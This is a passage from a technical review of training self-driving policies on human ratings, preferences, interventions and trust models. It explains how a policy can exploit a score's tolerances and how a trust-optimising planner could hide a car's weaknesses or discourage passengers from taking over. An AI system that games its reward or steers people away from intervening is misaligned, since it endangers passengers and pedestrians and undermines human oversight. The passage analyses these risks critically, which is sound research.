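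This did little harm in Motional's study, because the labels recorded only which drive had the higher score, so an 11-to-3 vote and a 14-to-0 vote received the same label. It would do more harm if a developer used the scores themselves as a reward in training, since the policy would be rewarded more for avoiding unnecessary lane changes than for avoiding people.

To measure severity, researchers would have to ask what people would accept to avoid an outcome. They could offer drives that avoid the pedestrian but have increasingly bad consequences, such as a harder collision with a vehicle, and look for the point at which the vote splits evenly. With enough such pairs, a linear score can estimate how much weight people give one outcome relative to the other. It can't do so from pairs in which nearly everyone would accept the consequence to avoid the pedestrian.

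### What the videos left out

The people in Motional's study watched simulated drives on a screen, which Helou and colleagues say makes speed and comfort hard to judge. None of the 14 rules covers comfort. Viewers could evidently notice large differences in speed, since 33 of 34 chose a drive that passed a pedestrian more closely over one that passed much faster. But a score learned from choices between videos can't determine how hard a planner may brake.

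The simulated world was also simple, with two small maps, constant sunshine, and no traffic lights, stop signs or bicycles. The rules omitted giving way to pedestrians on a crossing, an omission that Helou and colleagues noticed only when they looked at the crowd's choices. They recommend that future annotators comment on each choice. People also chose the drive they considered more reasonable, which may not be the one they would trust as passengers.

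As in Waymo's replays, other road users followed fixed paths whatever the car did. The viewers therefore never saw the main benefit of a legible stop, which is that a pedestrian can set off sooner because the car slowed early. Neither their votes nor a score fitted to those votes would reflect this benefit.

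## Training a driving policy on rated trajectories

Most driving policies first learn by imitation. Training adjusts the network until its planned paths resemble the ones the recorded cars actually took. A later stage of training uses ratings to make the network more likely to plan highly rated paths. We can follow a rating through every step of this process with Waymo's end-to-end driving dataset, because the company has published its scoring rules and outside researchers have trained policies on the scores.

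### How Waymo's raters score a trajectory

Xu and colleagues wanted rare and difficult scenes for their dataset. Automatic rules selected about 0.1% of the distance in one 6.4-million-mile set of recordings, and human reviewers kept roughly 30% of that. The dataset has 4,021 segments in eleven categories, such as pedestrians, debris on the road and vehicles cutting in.

In each segment, a labeller picks the moment of decision, the earliest point at which the problem is visible and the car has begun to respond. The policy receives the car's recent motion as an input, which may indicate that braking has started even if the policy has not detected the reason. A motion-prediction model then generates up to 64 trajectories from the moment of decision. Software sorts them by speed, acceleration and lane changes and passes a varied selection, usually fewer than twelve, to the rater. The rater chooses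 three, at least one of which must be a good response.

Each of the three trajectories starts with 10 points. The rater deducts 2 points for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for needless braking or inefficiency. Raters can deduct more when several faults occur together. Xu and colleagues treat 6 as the lowest score for a safe and feasible trajectory.

Under these rules, two trajectories with the same score can differ greatly in how dangerous they are. A near-miss with no other fault scores 8, and so does a harmless trajectory that brakes needlessly and then hesitates. A collision would probably lose more points, because it often also involves a late reaction or a broken law, but the basic deduction for safety is the same as for a near-miss.

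Waymo has released the scores for the 479 validation scenes. It keeps the scores for the 1,505 test scenes hidden, and researchers submit their policies' plans for the company to score.

### The rater feedback score

A policy rarely plans exactly one of the three rated trajectories. The rater feedback score therefore measures how far its plan is from each of them after 3 and 5 seconds, separately along the direction of travel (Δ<sub>long</sub>) and sideways (Δ<sub>lat</sub>). At each of these times, a trajectory that the raters gave *s* points contributes

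*s* × 0.1<sup>max(*m* − 1, 0)</sup>, where *m* = max(Δ<sub>long</sub>/τ<sub>long</sub>, Δ<sub>lat</sub>/τ<sub>lat</sub>)

The tolerances τ form a box around the rated position. A plan inside the box gets the full *s* points. Outside it, the points fall by a factor of ten each time *m* rises by 1. At high speed the box extends 4 metres ahead and behind and 1 metre to each side after 3 seconds, and 7.2 and 1.8 metres after 5 seconds. At lower speeds it shrinks. The scaling factor is 0.5 below 1.4 m/s, 1 from 11 m/s upwards, and in between

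scale(*v*) = 0.5 + 0.5 × (*v* − 1.4)/9.6

where *v* is the speed at the start of the rated trajectory. The plan takes the highest of the three contributions at each time. The score is the average for the two times, or 4 if the average is lower than that.

Suppose a car is travelling at 8 m/s, 20 metres from the line at a zebra crossing that a pedestrian is about to use. The scaling factor is 0.84, so the tolerances are 3.4 metres lengthwise and 0.84 metres sideways after 3 seconds, and 6.1 and 1.5 metres after 5 seconds. A rater has scored three trajectories. A gentle stop at the line, braking at 1.6 m/s², gets 10. An abrupt stop 12 metres short of the line gets 8, for needless braking and inefficiency. Driving on without slowing gets 4, for faults in safety, legality and reaction time. The table shows how five plans would score.

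| The policy's plan | Distance after 3 s | Distance after 5 s | Points at 3 s | Points at 5 s | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle stop at the line | 16.8 m | 20.0 m | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Full speed for 1.5 s, then braking at 4 m/s² to the line | 19.5 m | 20.0 m | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Gentle stop 6 m past the line | 18.5 m | 24.6 m | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Braking half as hard as the gentle stop | 20.4 m | 30.0 m | 8.6 | 2.3 | 5.4 |
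| Driving on | 24.0 m | 40.0 m | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The late stop scores 10 because it is close enough to the gentle stop at both times the score checks. A rater who scored it directly would probably deduct 2 points for reaction time and 1 for sudden braking. The score does not reflect the difference between these stops, which is what mattered most to the pedestrian in the legibility example. The car that stops on the crossing also scores 10. A plan could also pass a cyclist 0.8 metres closer than the rated trajectory does without losing any points.

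The score has a floor of 4, so a plan that would hit the pedestrian scores the same as a harmless plan that resembles none of the rated trajectories.

The rater feedback score needs some tolerance because there are many good ways to drive through a scene. The usual alternative, average displacement error, is the mean distance between the planned path and the one the recorded car took, so it penalises a good plan for differing from the recording. Among 19 entries to Waymo's benchmark, the two measures were only mildly related. The HMVLM policy had a worse displacement error than many others but was near the top on the rater feedback score.

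Xu and colleagues checked the score by changing a simple policy in ways they expected to improve it. The score rose as expected, from 7.14 to 7.22 with training on the dataset, to 7.30 with more cameras and to 7.39 when the policy sampled several plans. A better check would compare the formula's scores for the policies' own plans with raters' scores for the same plans.

### Using the score as a reward

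In *Poutine*, Rowe, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2025) trained a policy on these scores. They first taught a general vision-language model with 3 billion parameters to drive by imitation, using 83 hours of Japanese driving and 11 hours of Waymo driving. A larger model wrote captions explaining the recorded drives. It could see the path the car later took, so its explanations are after the fact.

Ratings came in at the last stage, when the researchers used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The policy generates a group of paths for the same scene, eight in Poutine's case, and each path receives a reward *r*. GRPO turns the rewards into advantages by comparing each path with the others in its group:

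advantage = (*r* − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Training then makes paths with positive advantages more likely and paths with negative ones less likely. The reward was the rescaled rater feedback score plus a reward for writing the path in the correct format. Training doesn't need a separate reward model, because the formula can score any path in a scene that has three rated trajectories.

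Suppose the policy generates four of the plans from the crossing example, all in the correct format:

| Plan | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Gentle stop at the line | 10 | +0.98 |
| Late, hard stop at the line | 10 | +0.98 |
| Braking half as hard | 5.4 | −0.72 |
| Driving on | 4 | −1.25 |

Training would teach the policy to stop for the pedestrian, but it would encourage the late stop as much as the gentle one. If all the plans in a group scored 4, every advantage would be zero and the policy would learn nothing from the scene, so the floor makes learning hardest in the scenes that the policy handles worst.

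Dividing by the standard deviation causes another problem, because it can give small and large score differences the same effect on training. Suppose the policy generates only two plans for each scene. In one scene, the plans score 10 and 9.8. In another, the plan that stops for someone scores 10 and the plan that doesn't stop scores 4. The advantages are +1 and −1 in both scenes.

Rawal, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found in *NORD* that GRPO's division by the spread of scores can keep a weak policy from improving much. They trained a weak policy by imitation on a fairly small part of NAVSIM, a public dataset that scores driving with a formula covering collisions, progress and comfort instead of human ratings. GRPO raised the policy's score only from 76.7 to 77.2, while Dr. GRPO, a variant that leaves out the division, raised it to 85.6. In most scenes, the weak policy produced a mixture of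 good and bad plans, and the division had reduced the influence of those scenes on training.

Rawal and colleagues trained their policy with the same variant on about 450 of Waymo's rated scenes, and it scored 7.71 on the hidden test. They compared GRPO with the variant only on NAVSIM, so their results don't show how much the division matters when the reward comes from raters.

### What the scores mean

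Poutine came first in Waymo's 2025 challenge with a score of 7.99 on the hidden test set. Before the training on ratings, it had scored 7.91. The gain of 0.08 is small, but this stage used fewer than 500 rated scenes and took only 12 hours on four graphics processors. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained on 416 of the rated scenes and tested on the other 63. The score rose there too, so what the policy learned also applied to new scenes.

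Before any training on ratings, the policy trained only by imitation scored 8.12 on the validation set, and the recorded drives, which Rowe and colleagues call the expert trajectories, scored 8.13. If every scene counts equally, the 0.01 gap adds up to about 5 points over 479 scenes, which is less than the difference between a 10 and the floor in a single scene. If scores vary by about 2 points from scene to scene, chance would move either average by about 0.09. The result therefore supports the claim that the policy and the recorded drives score about the same, but it can't show which is better.

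The policy may still drive worse than an expert, even though its average score matches that of the recorded drives. Those drives scored well below 10, although the raters had to include a good trajectory in every scene. Some may have been imperfect, and others reasonable but too far from the trajectory the raters liked. The recordings also mix human driving with driving by Waymo's own software. The policy could have reached the same average with different mistakes, and the score's floor makes it hard to tell whether those mistakes were harmless.

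The imitation-trained policy's score also fell from 8.12 on the validation set to 7.91 on the test set, a drop about twenty times as large as the difference between its score and that of the recorded drives. The test set may be harder because it includes cities that are absent from the rest of the data. Rowe and colleagues compared several versions of the policy on the validation set, and the highest of several scores tends to be slightly inflated by chance.

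Waymo's test is open-loop: it scores each plan once, without moving the car along it. Xu and colleagues chose this because realistic camera simulation would have taken too many resources, and they acknowledge it as a limitation. A policy that drifts slightly in every plan could score well on this test and still leave the lane after ten seconds of driving. Open-loop and driving results can also conflict, as they did when Seo and Joa removed Alpamayo 1.5's text.

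Seo and Joa also report a test score of 8.135, the highest among the published methods they list. They adapted Alpamayo 1.5 to Waymo's cameras and vehicle without retraining it, and learned only how strongly its text should influence each plan. The next best published method, DriveMA-4B, scored 8.079, and Poutine is now fifth. The leading score has risen by about 0.15 since Poutine, equivalent to avoiding one minor fault in every seven scenes.

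On 358 validation scenes that Seo and Joa kept out of training, their system scored 8.30, and Alpamayo 1.5 with its text at normal strength scored 8.24. The recorded drives scored 8.13 on the full validation set. The comparison is rough because the sets of scenes differ, but it suggests that a policy can outscore the recorded driving. Without driving the plans or having raters score them directly, we can't tell whether the higher scores mean better driving or a closer fit to the formula.

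Xu and colleagues conclude that this kind of training works best when the reward matches the measure used in the test. They compare Poutine with AutoVLA, which used displacement error as its reward and gained less. The two policies differed in their training data and in how they wrote out their reasoning, so the reward may not explain the whole difference. Using the same formula for training and testing makes the test less informative, because a policy that exploits the formula's tolerances will score well on both.

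### Learning directly from pairs

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a policy on pairs of trajectories. It uses the Bradley–Terry model but replaces the score with a measure of how much training has changed the policy. If π<sub>0</sub> is the probability that the original policy gives to a trajectory and π is the probability after training, the predicted chance that people prefer A to B is

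*P*(A over B) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−β × [ln(π(A)/π<sub>0</sub>(A)) − ln(π(B)/π<sub>0</sub>(B))]))

Training adjusts the policy to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. At the start, π equals π<sub>0</sub>, so the predicted probability of choosing A over B is 50%. If β is 1 and training doubles the policy's probability of A and halves that of B, the prediction rises to 80%. With a smaller β, the policy has to change more to fit the same choices.

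*VL-DPO* (Xu, Jerfel and colleagues, 2026) used a vision-language model to choose between trajectories, without training it on examples of human choices. The driving model generated several trajectories for each of Waymo's scenes, the vision-language model selected preference pairs from them, and the researchers used DPO to train the driving model on those pairs. They then tested the trained model against human ratings that they had kept out of training. Its rater feedback score was 11.9% higher than the original model's, and its displacement error was 10.0% lower.

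This is a larger relative gain than Poutine's, which was about 1%, but a weaker model has more room to improve, so the percentages don't show which method is better. Displacement error also fell, so part of the gain may come from plans that follow the recorded drives more closely. That would raise the rater feedback score wherever raters liked what the recorded car did.

The method could produce far more pairs than people have time to judge. But human ratings are used only in the test, so nothing in training corrects the vision-language model if it favours something that raters would score poorly. The test would reveal such an error only if it occurred in a scene that raters had scored and was larger than the tolerance.

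### Learning from interventions

A person who takes control of a car also shows that she prefers her own action to the car's. In *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) used these preferences to train a car in the driving simulator MetaDrive. A supervisor saw the car's predicted path for the next second and took over with a game controller if the path led to a crash or off the road.

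Each intervention produced several preferences. The training assumed that the supervisor's action was better than the car's at that moment and would also have been better at the next four predicted positions, which covered about 0.4 seconds. This taught the car what to do in dangerous positions that the supervisor had kept it from reaching. Extending the assumption further ahead made the results worse, because steering that is correct at one moment may be wrong half a second later.

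After 10,000 steps of training, 2,900 of them under human control, the car completed 76% of its test drives. With the best other method that Cai and colleagues tested with human supervisors, it completed 46%, and a human driver completed 95%. In a version with software as the supervisor, the preferences helped only when combined with imitation of the supervisor. The car completed 81% of its drives with both, 42% with imitation alone, and 4% with preferences alone.

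Cai and colleagues assume that the supervisor always knows the best action and carries it out accurately, and they tested the method only in simulation. The assumption is reasonable for someone whose job is to prevent crashes, but less so for an owner, who may take the wheel for reasons unrelated to the car's driving. The car would then learn to avoid an action that was fine. In a robotaxi without controls for passengers, only safety drivers and other staff could provide this kind of feedback.

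### Adding a reason to a preference

Pairwise votes don't show how serious a fault is. Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, address this by also asking people to give a reason for their preference. They tested the method in a top-down racing game, to which they added potholes and other cars. Before anyone gave a preference, a user drove for a few minutes in a learned simulation of the game and deliberately made dangerous mistakes. These mistakes happened only in the simulation, although the game recordings used to build it should also include some unsafe driving.

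People first say whether each clip in a pair is safe. If only one is, it automatically becomes the preferred clip and gets a label such as 1. If both are safe, people choose the one they prefer for any other reason, such as covering more distance, and it gets a weaker label, such as 0.75. The reward model then learns to predict these labels instead of simple choices.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a label of 0.75 means a score gap of ln 3, or about 1.1, however many people agree. A label of 1 has no finite gap, so training keeps pushing the two scores apart. When the model scores two clips equally, a safety label of 1 pushes the scores apart twice as strongly as a label of 0.75, because it is twice as far from 0.5. With labels set this way, a unanimous vote for an unnecessary detail would no longer outweigh a divided vote about hitting a person.

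Kazantzidis and colleagues report that the reasons can significantly improve safety, or a particular aspect of it, though performance or other aspects of safety sometimes get worse. They also prove that safety labels have more influence while the reward model is uncertain. They present this as proof that reward models trained this way put safety first, but it doesn't rule out many preferences for speed outweighing a few about safety.

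The developer also chooses how much each reason counts. In the version with several reasons, the developer ranks hitting a car, driving over a pothole and leaving the track, and the most serious fault in a pair determines the label. People report which fault they saw, but not how much worse it is than another. In the simpler version, two unsafe clips are labeled a tie, so the model can't learn that a scrape is better than a head-on crash.

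Waymo's raters also deduct points for individual faults, but the rater feedback score uses only the total. A developer with access to the individual deductions could separate out the safety faults and give them priority, as a rulebook does.

### Rewards from brain signals

Choosing between clips takes time, so Zhuang, Chang and colleagues (2026) tried using people's brain activity instead in *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control*. They analysed EEG recordings from 20 people who drove in a virtual-reality headset behind a car that braked without warning. Surprising events usually produce a peak in the EEG about 300 to 500 milliseconds later. The researchers trained a small network to predict from the view of the road whether the peak would be large. It was right 82% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing.

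Training then used the network's prediction as a penalty, so it needed no further recordings. The policy learned to control the accelerator and brake in the CARLA simulator. At each step, it lost up to 1 point if the network predicted a large response. It lost 100 points for a collision and 1 for standing almost still, and the reward also encouraged a suitable gap to the car in front.

For comparison, the researchers trained another policy on 2,000 choices between two-second clips, which took three people about ten hours in total. The table shows the average driving score out of 100 over five training runs and the spread between runs.

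| Additional reward | Emergency braking | Left turn |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 ± 19 | 45 ± 19 |
| Choices between clips | 66 ± 39 | 49 ± 28 |
| Predicted brain response | 79 ± 31 | 57 ± 10 |

In emergency braking, the brain-based penalty clearly did better than no additional reward. Its lead over training on people's choices is much less certain. If the spreads are standard deviations, that lead is 13 points with a standard error of about 22 in emergency braking, and 8 points with a standard error of about 13 in the left turn. The choices also came from only three people.

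There is little reason to regard the signal as a measure of trust. The peak was much larger when participants had to brake themselves than when software braked for them, which suggests that the signal reflects the demands of responding. A passenger doesn't have to respond, so her signal would probably be weaker even if she was more worried. The prediction network is also specific to each scenario, as Zhuang and colleagues acknowledge. It may have learned little more than that a braking car close ahead is alarming, and a developer could write a penalty for that situation without recording brain activity.

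### Raters are not riders

Waymo's raters apply a list of criteria that the company wrote. A policy trained on their scores learns to satisfy these criteria as far as the formula captures them. None of these experiments included passengers' opinions, so they don't show whether passengers would trust the resulting car.

Waymo's rating criteria and passengers' wishes probably overlap a good deal, because few people would trust a car that nearly hits someone. But they can conflict over how cautiously the car should drive. Raters deduct one point for overly conservative braking and another for inefficiency, which together equal the deduction for a safety fault. In the simulator studies by Basu and colleagues and by Haselberger and colleagues, people tended to prefer a car that drove more defensively than they did themselves. A policy trained on Waymo's scores might therefore learn to brake less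 than its passengers would like. Waymo made this choice itself and may have good reasons for it, since a hesitant car delays other traffic.

Developers could test for such conflicts by having passengers ride through some of the rated manoeuvres on a closed course and report their trust. If passengers trusted the manoeuvre rated 8 more than the one rated 10, developers would know which criterion to reconsider. Without such a comparison, a higher rater feedback score is not evidence of higher trust.

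Robotaxi passengers could supply ratings directly, but none of the training methods described here uses them, and Xu and colleagues describe only the work of trained raters. Operators may still use passenger ratings internally without publishing how.

It would be difficult to train a driving policy on ratings of whole rides. A 15-minute ride contains 180 five-second plans, and a single rating doesn't show which of them the passenger disliked. The rating may also reflect the price, the wait or a dirty seat. With enough rides, a developer could estimate how much a particular manoeuvre lowers the average rating, but rare and dangerous manoeuvres would appear in too few rides for a reliable estimate.

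An operator could instead use passengers' low ratings to choose which ride recordings to send to trained raters. The raters would apply the company's criteria, so those criteria would still determine what the policy learns.

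## Adjusting the drive to one passenger's trust and comfort

A policy trained on pooled ratings drives the same way for everyone. A car could instead estimate how much its current passenger trusts it, or how she likes to travel, and choose its route or driving style to suit her. The benefit to her depends on how much people differ.

### Believers, oscillators and disbelievers

*Building Trust Profiles in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Avetisyan, Ayoub and colleagues, 2023) studied 70 students who played Tetris while software drove the car in a desktop simulator. Each student met eight hazards or alarms. In one condition, all eight of the car's take-over requests were correct. In another, four were false alarms, and in the third, the car gave no warning of four hazards. The students rated their trust every 25 seconds. An algorithm sorted them into three groups using 48 measurements, including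 trust, personality, emotions and the car's performance. The table gives each group's average trust on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Group | People | General trust beforehand | Trust in automated cars beforehand | Trust during the drive | Course during the drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believers | 31 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.69 | Rose |
| Oscillators | 23 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.61 | Swung with recent events |
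| Disbelievers | 16 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.45 | Fell or stayed low |

The oscillators had the most trust before the drive but less than the believers during it, so a questionnaire before the ride would have ranked these two groups in the wrong order. The groups are not sharply separate, since average trust differs by 0.24 between believers and disbelievers, while the standard deviation among the disbelievers is 0.26. Because the algorithm also used the car's performance, some disbelievers may have had a car that performed worse.

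Personality is not very useful for identifying the groups. Avetisyan and colleagues report that disbelievers were less agreeable than oscillators and that agreeableness differed significantly between the groups (p = 0.033), but their test statistic corresponds to a p-value of about 0.09. Tracking how a passenger's trust changes during the ride would probably be more informative than measuring her personality.

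### Trust as a hidden quantity

A car can't observe trust directly, but it can observe whether a driver takes over, and it can ask her for a rating. Sheng, Pakdamanian and colleagues (2021), in *Planning for Automated Vehicles with Human Trust*, built a route planner on this basis. They used a partially observable Markov decision process, a model for choosing actions when part of the situation is hidden. The planner knows where the car is, what incident lies ahead and whether the car can handle it. The driver's trust, on a scale from 1 to 7, is hidden. After each incident, the planner predicts the new trust from a normal distribution:

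trust after ~ *N*(α × trust before + β, σ²)

The values of α, β and σ depend on the incident, on whether the driver took over and on whether the car handled the incident successfully. If α is small, current trust depends more on the latest event than on earlier trust, as seemed to be the case for the oscillators. The model treats a rating as the hidden trust plus random error.

To estimate these values, the researchers ran an online study in which 100 people watched nine videos of a car approaching a pedestrian, an obstacle or an oncoming truck. Viewers said whether they would take over, watched the outcome and rated their trust. Trust tended to rise when they let the car handle the incident, and to stay the same or fall when they took over. For ethical reasons, the videos contained no crashes or near-crashes, so the model isn't based on any data about how trust falls after a failure.

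The planner chooses the route with the highest expected total reward:

| Incident | Car copes | Car fails | Driver takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 3 | −9 | 0 |
| Obstacle | 2 | −6 | 0 |
| Oncoming truck | 1 | 0 | 0 |

An empty road earns 5. Manual driving earns nothing because Sheng and colleagues want the driver to be free to read or use her phone. Trust does not appear in this table. It affects the choice of route because a driver with more trust is less likely to take over:

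*P*(leaves it to the car) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−[*b* × *r*<sub>success</sub> + (1 − *b*) × *r*<sub>failure</sub>]))

Here *b* is the driver's belief that the car will handle the situation, which depends on her trust, and the two values of *r* are the rewards from the table. For a pedestrian, the expression in square brackets is 12*b* − 9, so a driver who is 75% sure the car will handle the situation is as likely to take over as not.

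Suppose that a car must pass a truck and a pedestrian, and can choose which to pass first. It assigns equal probabilities to the driver's trust being 3 or 5, and *b* is 62% at a trust of 3 and 82% at a trust of 5 (invented values). The driver always leaves the truck to the car, the car handles both incidents, and passing the truck safely moves her trust halfway towards 6.

| Order | Leaves the pedestrian to the car, if trust starts at 3 | If trust starts at 5 | Average | Expected reward |
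|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian, then truck | 18% | 69% | 44% | 2.3 |
| Truck, then pedestrian | 58% | 77% | 68% | 3.0 |

The planner therefore takes the road with the truck first. It also updates its estimate of the driver's trust based on her actions. If she met the pedestrian first and took over, Bayes' rule would raise from 50% to 73% the probability that her trust had been 3, which would strengthen the case for an easy road next.

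### Trust-based routes in the simulator

Sheng and colleagues compared two routes through a small map, each with one pedestrian, one obstacle, one truck and one empty stretch. The planner chose a route with the pedestrian first when its take-over model left out trust, and one with the truck first and the pedestrian last when the model included it. Eleven people rode each route in a moving simulator with a steering wheel, so they could take over.

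People on the trust-based route earned significantly more reward, *F*(1, 20) = 9.14. Because the car never failed, anyone who never took over would have earned 11 points on either route, so the difference came entirely from take-overs. The result supports the narrow claim that drivers are more willing to leave a pedestrian to the car after seeing it handle easier incidents.

Average trust was also generally higher on the trust-based route, but it fell at the obstacle and again at the pedestrian. On the other route, it fell sharply at the pedestrian and then slowly recovered. Afterwards, the trust-based group gave more positive answers about the car's safety and reliability. With only 11 people per group, though, a few unusually trusting drivers could have influenced the averages.

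The take-over formula fits the truck poorly. It predicts that even a driver who was certain the car would cope would take over 27% of the time, because the reward for success is only 1. But none of the 22 participants took over for the truck. The formula uses the same rewards for the planner's objective and the driver's fears, and there is no reason these should match.

The planner can also optimize for trust directly. In tests by Sheng and colleagues, it chose the shortest route when it optimized only for distance, a longer one when it optimized only for trust on arrival, and a third route between the two when it weighted them equally. A developer still has to decide how much extra distance a gain in trust is worth.

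Yu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Trust-Aware Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration under Distribution Temporal Logic Specifications*, replaced the weights with explicit requirements. The car had to visit certain junctions in a set order without letting trust fall below 2, and to arrive with at least a 50% probability that trust was 6 or more. The planner used the trust model from the earlier online study to look for the route most likely to meet all these requirements. The minimum of 2 had no effect, because the formula treats trust as too low only if the probability of the lowest level exceeds 100%.

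Twenty-one people rode both trust-aware and shortest routes in a fixed simulator. The trust-aware rides met the requirements 85% of the time, compared with 77.5% for the shortest routes. These percentages fit 34 and 31 rides out of 40, a difference of about three rides. Average trust was 4.60 on the trust-aware routes and 4.39 on the shortest ones. Yu and colleagues report no significance test for either comparison. The trust-aware rides could also be longer, because the car switched to the shortest route only if it had not arrived after 20 junctions, on a map with 12. Longer rides might raise trust by giving people more time to get used to the car.

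The researchers noticed that repeatedly seeing the car handle the same incident did not always raise trust, and that people whose trust stayed low for a long time struggled to regain it. Participants also said they might have trusted the car more if they had noticed it braking earlier for pedestrians. Earlier braking would require changing how the car drives, which a route planner can't do.

### Avoiding a weakness or hiding it

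If a car handles roundabouts badly, a planner can choose a road without any. This makes the passenger safer as well as more trusting, and it would be sensible even if her trust didn't matter. But a planner designed to increase trust can also do so without reducing her risk. For example, if the car makes equally many mistakes on two roads, the planner can choose the one where she is less likely to notice them. It can also build up her trust on easy roads so that she doesn't intervene at the roundabout.

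The car in the 2021 study could handle every incident, so the trust-based route did not hide any of its weaknesses. With a weaker car, the same rewards could be dangerous. If the car failed with one pedestrian in ten, leaving it in control would give an average reward of 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 9 = 1.8, while taking over would still give 0. The planner would therefore favour routes that discouraged the driver from taking over. The rewards would favour a take-over only if the car failed with more than one pedestrian in four.

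A developer can check for this by removing trust from the planner, keeping the car's true failure rates, and planning the route again. If the car still makes the detour, the detour avoids something the car handles poorly. If the car now takes the direct road and would fail no more often there, the detour served only the passenger's trust.

Such a detour can still be reasonable. Sheng and colleagues give the example of a driver who prefers a longer motorway route because she doubts the car can cope with pedestrians in town. But if the car avoids roundabouts without telling her why, she doesn't learn that it handles them poorly and may trust it too much when it next has to use one.

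### Fitting a style to one person

A car can adjust its driving style as well as its route. In *MAVERIC*, Schrum, Sumner and colleagues (2023) tried to learn a person's driving style from about ten minutes of their driving on a simulated motorway. Their neural network represents each driver by three numbers. It uses these numbers and the surrounding traffic to predict what speed and following distance the driver would choose and when they would change lane. Conventional controllers then carry out the predicted choices within safety limits.

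The researchers trained the network on 30 people, including four professional drivers who also demonstrated aggressive and cautious driving. The network learned which direction of change in the three numbers describing a driver's style corresponds to higher self-reported aggressiveness, so the car can copy a driver's style and then make it more or less aggressive. People often misjudge their own style, which makes self-reports an imperfect label, but drivers further along this direction did drive faster. Drivers' average speeds ranged from 54.5 to 78.6 mph on a road with a 55 mph limit, so a car that copied some of these drivers would also speed.

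Another 24 people drove in a moving simulator, then rode in it as it drove in a copy of their own style, a bolder version and a calmer version. The copy matched their speed with 94% accuracy and their number of lane changes with 81%. More than 20% preferred the bolder version to the copy, and more than 25% preferred the calmer one. Conscientious people tended to trust the calmer version more, and people who said they drove fast the bolder one. Schrum and colleagues present these correlations as exploratory. Their system can adjust the driving style, but it has no rule yet for how far to adjust it for a particular passenger.

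*Drive My Way* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a written profile of the driver's background, experience and habits. Thirty people filled in a questionnaire and drove through twenty scenarios in the CARLA simulator. One network turned each person's profile into a list of numbers, and another did the same for their driving. Training brought the two lists closer together when they came from the same person and pushed them apart otherwise. The system can therefore estimate a new driver's style from a profile alone.

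The researchers adapted the driving policy to 25 of the drivers and kept five for testing. They report results for two drivers from each group. On 12 test routes, software assigned the policy's driving to the right cluster of similar drivers 11 times for each driver used in the adaptation and 10 times for each driver kept for testing. Ten evaluators compared the policy's driving with the drivers' own recordings and rated the similarity between 7.8 and 8.7 out of 10. No passengers rode in the simulated car, and the evaluators rated similarity, not trust or comfort.

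The policy also responds to requests such as "I'm late for work". A language model converts the request into weights for safety, efficiency and comfort, a preferred speed and a minimum time to collision, and experts review the results. The car averaged 7.7 m/s and completed 67% of its routes with aggressive requests, compared with 6.2 m/s and 72% with conservative ones. Aggressive requests also lower the minimum time to collision, which reduces the safety margin for pedestrians as well as the passenger.

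### Learning from emotion and motion sickness

Mo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving*, designed a controller that works without a record of the passenger's driving. It plans ten seconds ahead on a motorway and replans every quarter of a second. Half of its objective is a fixed penalty for collision risk, and the other half depends on three weights it learns for speed, acceleration and predicted motion sickness. The prediction uses a model of how sickness builds up in a particular person when what she sees conflicts with the motion she feels.

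The controller learns the weights by comparing one-minute drives. It treats the drive with the higher average emotion score as the one the passenger preferred, and fits the Bradley–Terry model to these preferences. Each set of weights came from 256 drives, which would take a real passenger more than four hours. All the passengers in the study were imaginary. The researchers wrote formulas for the emotions of three passengers and tested each at three levels of susceptibility to motion sickness.

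Average emotion improved in seven of the nine cases, but each average covers only four test drives. In two of the seven, a large gain in one drive outweighed losses in the other three. For "Alice", whose emotion depended only on speed, the car drove faster in every case. When she was highly susceptible to motion sickness, her average predicted sickness rose from 0.55 to 1.14 on a scale where 10 means vomiting. The controller would also learn not to adjust for a real passenger's nausea if an emotion sensor failed to detect it.

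"Zoey" liked speed until her sickness reached 1, and then became extremely unhappy. At high susceptibility, the learned controller kept her sickness below 1 in three drives but let it exceed 1 for 7.75 seconds in the fourth, and her average emotion fell from 0.75 to −33.25. A strict limit on sickness would suit her better than a weighted sum, which trades a little more sickness for more speed even when the passenger would not accept that trade.

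A separate safety check could override the planned command, and the full system had no collisions. But when the planner found no solution or the safety check intervened, the car sometimes exceeded its motion limits. Its sideways acceleration once reached 11.7 m/s², when the limit was 2.2 m/s². Mo and colleagues say these backup systems must respect the same limits before anyone builds the controller into a vehicle.

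### Fixed limits instead of learned preferences

A developer can also set comfort limits in advance, without learning anything about the passenger. Rothenhäusler, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Comfort by Construction*, did this by restricting the actions a policy can choose. Every tenth of a second, their software calculates which combinations of acceleration and steering would keep the car's acceleration and jerk within the limits. It then spreads the policy's 91 possible actions over those combinations.

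One alternative is to keep a fixed list of actions and reduce any that exceed the limits, but the policy then loses fine control at high speed. Even slight steering at that speed produces strong sideways acceleration, so most of the actions are reduced to the same few permitted values. Another alternative is to subtract points for harsh driving during training, but the policy will still drive harshly whenever doing so gains more points than it loses.

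The researchers trained policies on 80,000 recorded traffic scenes and tested them in simulation, without passengers, on another 10,000. One set of limits reflects the extremes of human driving, and a tighter set reflects what seated passengers find comfortable.

| Limits | Reached the goal | Collided | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.7% | 0.48% | 0.25% |
| Extremes of human driving | 96.9% | 1.65% | 0.71% |
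| Passenger comfort | 92.7% | 2.27% | 1.15% |

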